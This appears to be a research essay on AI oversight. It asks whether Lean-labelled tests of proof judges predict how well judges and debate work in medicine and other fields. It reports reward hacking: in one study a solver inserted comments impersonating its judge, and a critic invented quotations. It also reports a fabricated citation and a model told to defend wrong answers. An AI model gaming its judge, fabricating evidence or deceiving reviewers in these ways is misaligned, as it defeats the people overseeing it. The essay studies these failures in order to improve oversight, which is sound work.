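Lean would be most useful where the marks are in doubt. GPT-OSS-120B's marks differed from the human marks on 36 of the 292 test proofs in the Open Proof Corpus. A researcher could formalize only the disputed step in each of those 36, which is far less work than formalizing every proof. If Lean accepted a counterexample to the step, the proof would be flawed. The researcher should also check a random sample of the other 256 proofs, because the model and the human marker may have made the same mistake.

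Lean could also help referees with a claim like the supposed fact about matroids. A formal disproof would have let them reject the solution at once and saved them the time they spent looking for a proof. A formal proof would have shown that the claim was true, but the solution would still have lacked an argument for it, and the referees would have had to decide how serious that gap was.

Some errors would get past Lean unless a person checked the citations. One First Proof solution in geometry attributed a theorem to a paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper doesn't contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement the system had to prove. A formalizer that assumed all cited results would turn this solution into a very short Lean proof, and the kernel would accept it. All three referees noticed that the theorem was invented.

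Lean catches errors like the "almost everywhere" one well, because a formal theorem has to state where it holds. But Mathlib still lacks many of the definitions that research on differential equations needs, so specialists will have to label proofs in that field for some time.

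## What the results say about oversight outside mathematics

Brando Miranda, a researcher at Stanford University, thinks judging prose proofs will soon be unnecessary. If an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, Lean's kernel checks the proof. A judge then only has to decide whether the formal statement matches what people meant.

Miranda's *Asking the Right Question* (April 2026) proposed this as a division of labour, with a person checking the short statement and Lean checking the long proof. His *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (June 2026) applied it to QEDBench, which tests how well models mark university-level proofs. He argues that such benchmarks measure the checking of proofs, which Lean does automatically, and leave out the checking of statements, which needs a judge.

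Miranda is largely right about readers who only want to know whether a theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard did what Miranda recommends when he refused to read the 12-page Grothendieck counterexample and asked for Lean code. When an AI-written Lean proof is too long to read, people only have to trust the kernel, so *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) is mistaken in Lean's case when it objects that they have to trust the system that wrote the proof.

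Miranda's argument is weaker outside mathematics because people would still have to judge the assumptions a formal proof starts from. He suggests that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be expressed formally. Lean could then confirm that a treatment is the best choice given certain figures for its risks and benefits, but somebody would still have to decide whether the figures are right and how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one.

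### Lean as a wind tunnel

The reply to Miranda is that the experiment uses Lean to measure judges who will later work where no checker exists. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, compare this kind of test to a wind tunnel. They asked AI models to judge solutions to mathematics problems. They withheld the known answers from the models and used them only to score the judgments.

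Comparing the judge's verdicts with the hidden answers exposed errors that the verdicts alone would have missed. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the false acceptance rate rose from 12% to 55% as the model writing the solutions grew from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. The researchers think the larger model's mistakes were subtler. In another test, they repeatedly retrained a model on corrections of the answers the judge had rejected. According to the judge's verdicts, the share of wrong answers reaching users stayed at about 3%, but the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. This test was a single training run on grade-school problems.

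So researchers who have an answer key can still learn from testing a judge without one. But the reply assumes that what they learn about judges in mathematics holds elsewhere. Engineers can use a wind tunnel because they know how air flow around a small model relates to the flow around a full-size aircraft. Nobody has a comparable theory for judges, and Rajput and colleagues did not test their results outside mathematics.

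The results could carry over to other fields in part. A judge's false acceptance rate will probably differ between proofs and medical advice, but the form of help that works best for judging proofs might also work best for judging medical advice. How likely this is depends on how mathematics differs from other fields.

### Precise claims and separate steps

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when a person can rely on a model's claim by checking parts of it, without seeing how the model reached it. The main example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. The organizer first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for instance that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

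If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of the J requirements fails, so a random check has at least a 1 in J chance of hitting it, whatever the model says. If the organizer carries out each check correctly with probability c, then:

```
chance that a bad schedule passes one check  ≤  1 − c/J
chance that it passes n checks               ≤  (1 − c/J)^n
```

With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, bringing this chance below 5% takes 332 checks, so the organizer would do better to go through the whole list. Other claims are much easier to check. A well-known random test for the product of two matrices catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Five such tests, each carried out correctly with probability 0.99, miss a wrong product only about 3% of the time. But more checks aren't always better, because each is another chance to reject a correct claim by mistake.

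These guarantees require a definite truth and checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Proofs come fairly close to meeting both conditions because their steps are written down. Medical advice can be wrong because it leaves out a drug interaction, and a judge can't sample omissions at random the way they can sample written steps. Help that works by splitting an argument into pieces or pointing to a bad step will therefore probably look more useful in mathematics than it is elsewhere.

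### Which theorems the judges see

Lean can help label a proof only if somebody can state the theorem using the definitions available. Theorems that can be stated this way tend to use standard, well-documented concepts, which probably makes their proofs easier to judge, especially for AI models trained on similar material. This too would make judges perform better in these tests than they would elsewhere.

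A simulation in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives an idea of how much the choice of questions can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered multiple-choice questions, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could challenge its answers before accepting or rejecting them. The researchers used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a harder set from Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often Haiku accepted Sonnet's first answer without any change:

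| Questions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 15% | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32% | 25% |

In these tests, which involved no people, Haiku's verdicts were useful on the first set and worthless on the second, although the models and procedure were the same. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, still did fairly well on the harder questions, accepting 73% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones.

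The best choice of judge can also depend on the subject. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) examined how well one model can detect another's wrong answers. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, judges detected more errors the stronger they were relative to the answering model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, relative strength had no significant relationship with error detection. Someone who had tested only mathematics might have concluded that using a stronger judge doesn't help.

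Testing judges on theorems could also make them look worse than they would be in fields where everyday experience helps. A patient who reads medical advice knows something about her own body, but a student reading a research proof has no everyday experience to draw on.

### Honest mistakes and persuasion

Most flawed proofs in the experiment would contain mistakes that a model made while trying to write a correct proof. A model trained to win a judge's approval has a different incentive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such training concentrates a model's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

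Kenton and colleagues observed something like this in their 2026 study. A smaller model judged solutions to mathematics problems, and its judgments determined the solver's reward. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

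Adding a critic, trained at the same time, largely prevented this. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the known answers. But it received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution, so by the end of training it rarely confirmed correct solutions, even when the researchers told it to. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations from the solution and criticized those.

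A false acceptance rate measured on honest mistakes therefore probably understates the rate for a system trained on approval. Telling a model to deceive may not be an adequate substitute for such training. In another simulation in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Sonnet was told to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, and Haiku accepted only 6–9% of them, compared with 15% when Sonnet was genuinely mistaken. The comparison is rough because there were only 47 genuine mistakes, and they presumably came from the harder questions. A better test would train a prover on the judges' approval and use Lean only to help score the verdicts.

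The study by Kenton and colleagues may underestimate how well debate works, given one of its caveats. They scored only final answers, so a judge who found a mistake still had to work out the correct answer, which is harder than finding the mistake. Judges who only have to decide whether a proof is sound don't have this extra task.

The researchers also point out that their judge and solver had similar designs and training, so a person supervising a far more capable system might fail in other ways. But if developers use each generation of models to supervise the next, the experiment would be quite realistic.

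### Disputed facts and values

Judges in other fields often start with an opinion, which people rarely have about a lemma. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports on 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers to a more specific question.

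Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The debate group started 10 points lower, so some of its improvement may be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Experiments with model judges may therefore not predict how people will respond to the same help.

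In the study by Kenton and colleagues, weaker AI judges gained little or nothing from debate on mathematics. If people with mistaken beliefs benefit more from debate, an experiment on proofs could lead readers to underestimate what debate can do elsewhere. It could also lead them to overestimate the judges, because it doesn't test how judges handle claims they want to be true. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no objective answer.

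Oversight sometimes requires judgments that checking a proof doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the decision whether a new AI system is safe to deploy, which requires weighing many uncertain studies together. If ten independent studies each have a 30% chance of missing a serious problem, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if the studies all rely on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and hides the problem from all of them, the chance is at least 10%. A judge of proofs never has to estimate how much pieces of evidence depend on one another, so a good score on proofs wouldn't show whether the judge can do it.

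Disagreements about values are even further from mathematics. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* excludes preferences and contested judgments from its guarantees. An experiment could test whether people understand the consequences of a policy, but not whether they were right to prefer that policy, because there is no answer key for preferences.

### What mathematics offers in return

Despite these differences, proofs have advantages over the quizzes that many oversight experiments use. In some quizzes, debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see, so the judge's score can improve without the judge getting better at evaluating arguments. In others, like the one by Carro and colleagues, the judge may already know the answer. With a difficult proof, the judge can see every line and still not know whether it is sound. People will face the same problem when they supervise more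 capable systems.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing non-experts on tasks that experts can mark, but this, like sandwiching, is limited by its reliance on experts for the right answer. Lean also reduces that reliance, although experts still have to decide whether a true step has enough justification.

### Testing whether the results transfer

The best way to find out how far the results generalize is to give the same judges the same forms of help in several fields. The first could use proofs labelled with Lean, and the second could use programs labelled by test cases. The third should be one where the answer is known only later. For example, a model could argue that a planned drug trial will reach its main goal, and before anyone knows the result, the judges would say whether they believe the argument. For AI judges, Bowkis and colleagues suggest the faster option of using research finished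 after the models' training data ends.

Elasky and colleagues have already made this kind of comparison with AI judges. The judges' errors on grid puzzles came mostly from adopting the first model's way of looking at the problem, while their errors on programming problems came from taking shortcuts, so a remedy for one may not help with the other. While building a related benchmark, the researchers also found test cases that didn't match the task description, so labels for programs need an audit too.

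The labels for drug trials are weaker. A good argument that a trial has a 70% chance of success will look wrong 30% of the time, so researchers should compare average Brier scores over many trials. They should also choose material on which unaided judges do about equally well in each field. Otherwise, a difference between fields might reflect only how hard the questions were.

Suppose the researchers compare judges who read a critique with judges who get no help. The table gives some invented results, as changes in the false acceptance rate in percentage points. For the trials, this is the share of failed predictions that judges accepted:

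| Proofs | Programs | Drug trials | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | −10 | −8 | Evidence for transfer |
| −12 | −10 | 0 | The benefit may depend on precise, checkable claims |
| −12 | −10 | +6 | Relying on the results for proofs would do harm |
| 0 | 0 | −10 | Mathematics underestimates the critique |

The first pattern would count as evidence only if judges didn't also reject many more good arguments. It would be more convincing if the researchers had used the results on proofs to predict the results in the other two columns in advance. They should also check whether the same people do well in all three fields, because a critique could help in every field even if skill at judging proofs is a poor predictor of skill at judging drug trials.

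Such a comparison needs at least 400 flawed arguments per condition in each field. With that many, and a false acceptance rate of about 20%, the margin of error on the difference between two fields' improvements is about 8 points, which is only just small enough to distinguish the first pattern from the second. With 100, the margin is about 16 points, which is too wide.

The researchers could also test a rule instead of a score. Elasky and colleagues proposed that critiques help only if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. If this rule correctly predicted where critiques help in all three fields, the researchers would have more reason to rely on it in a fourth. But where no answers exist, they could see only whether the judge was checking the claims, because nobody can measure whether the critic is better than the judge.
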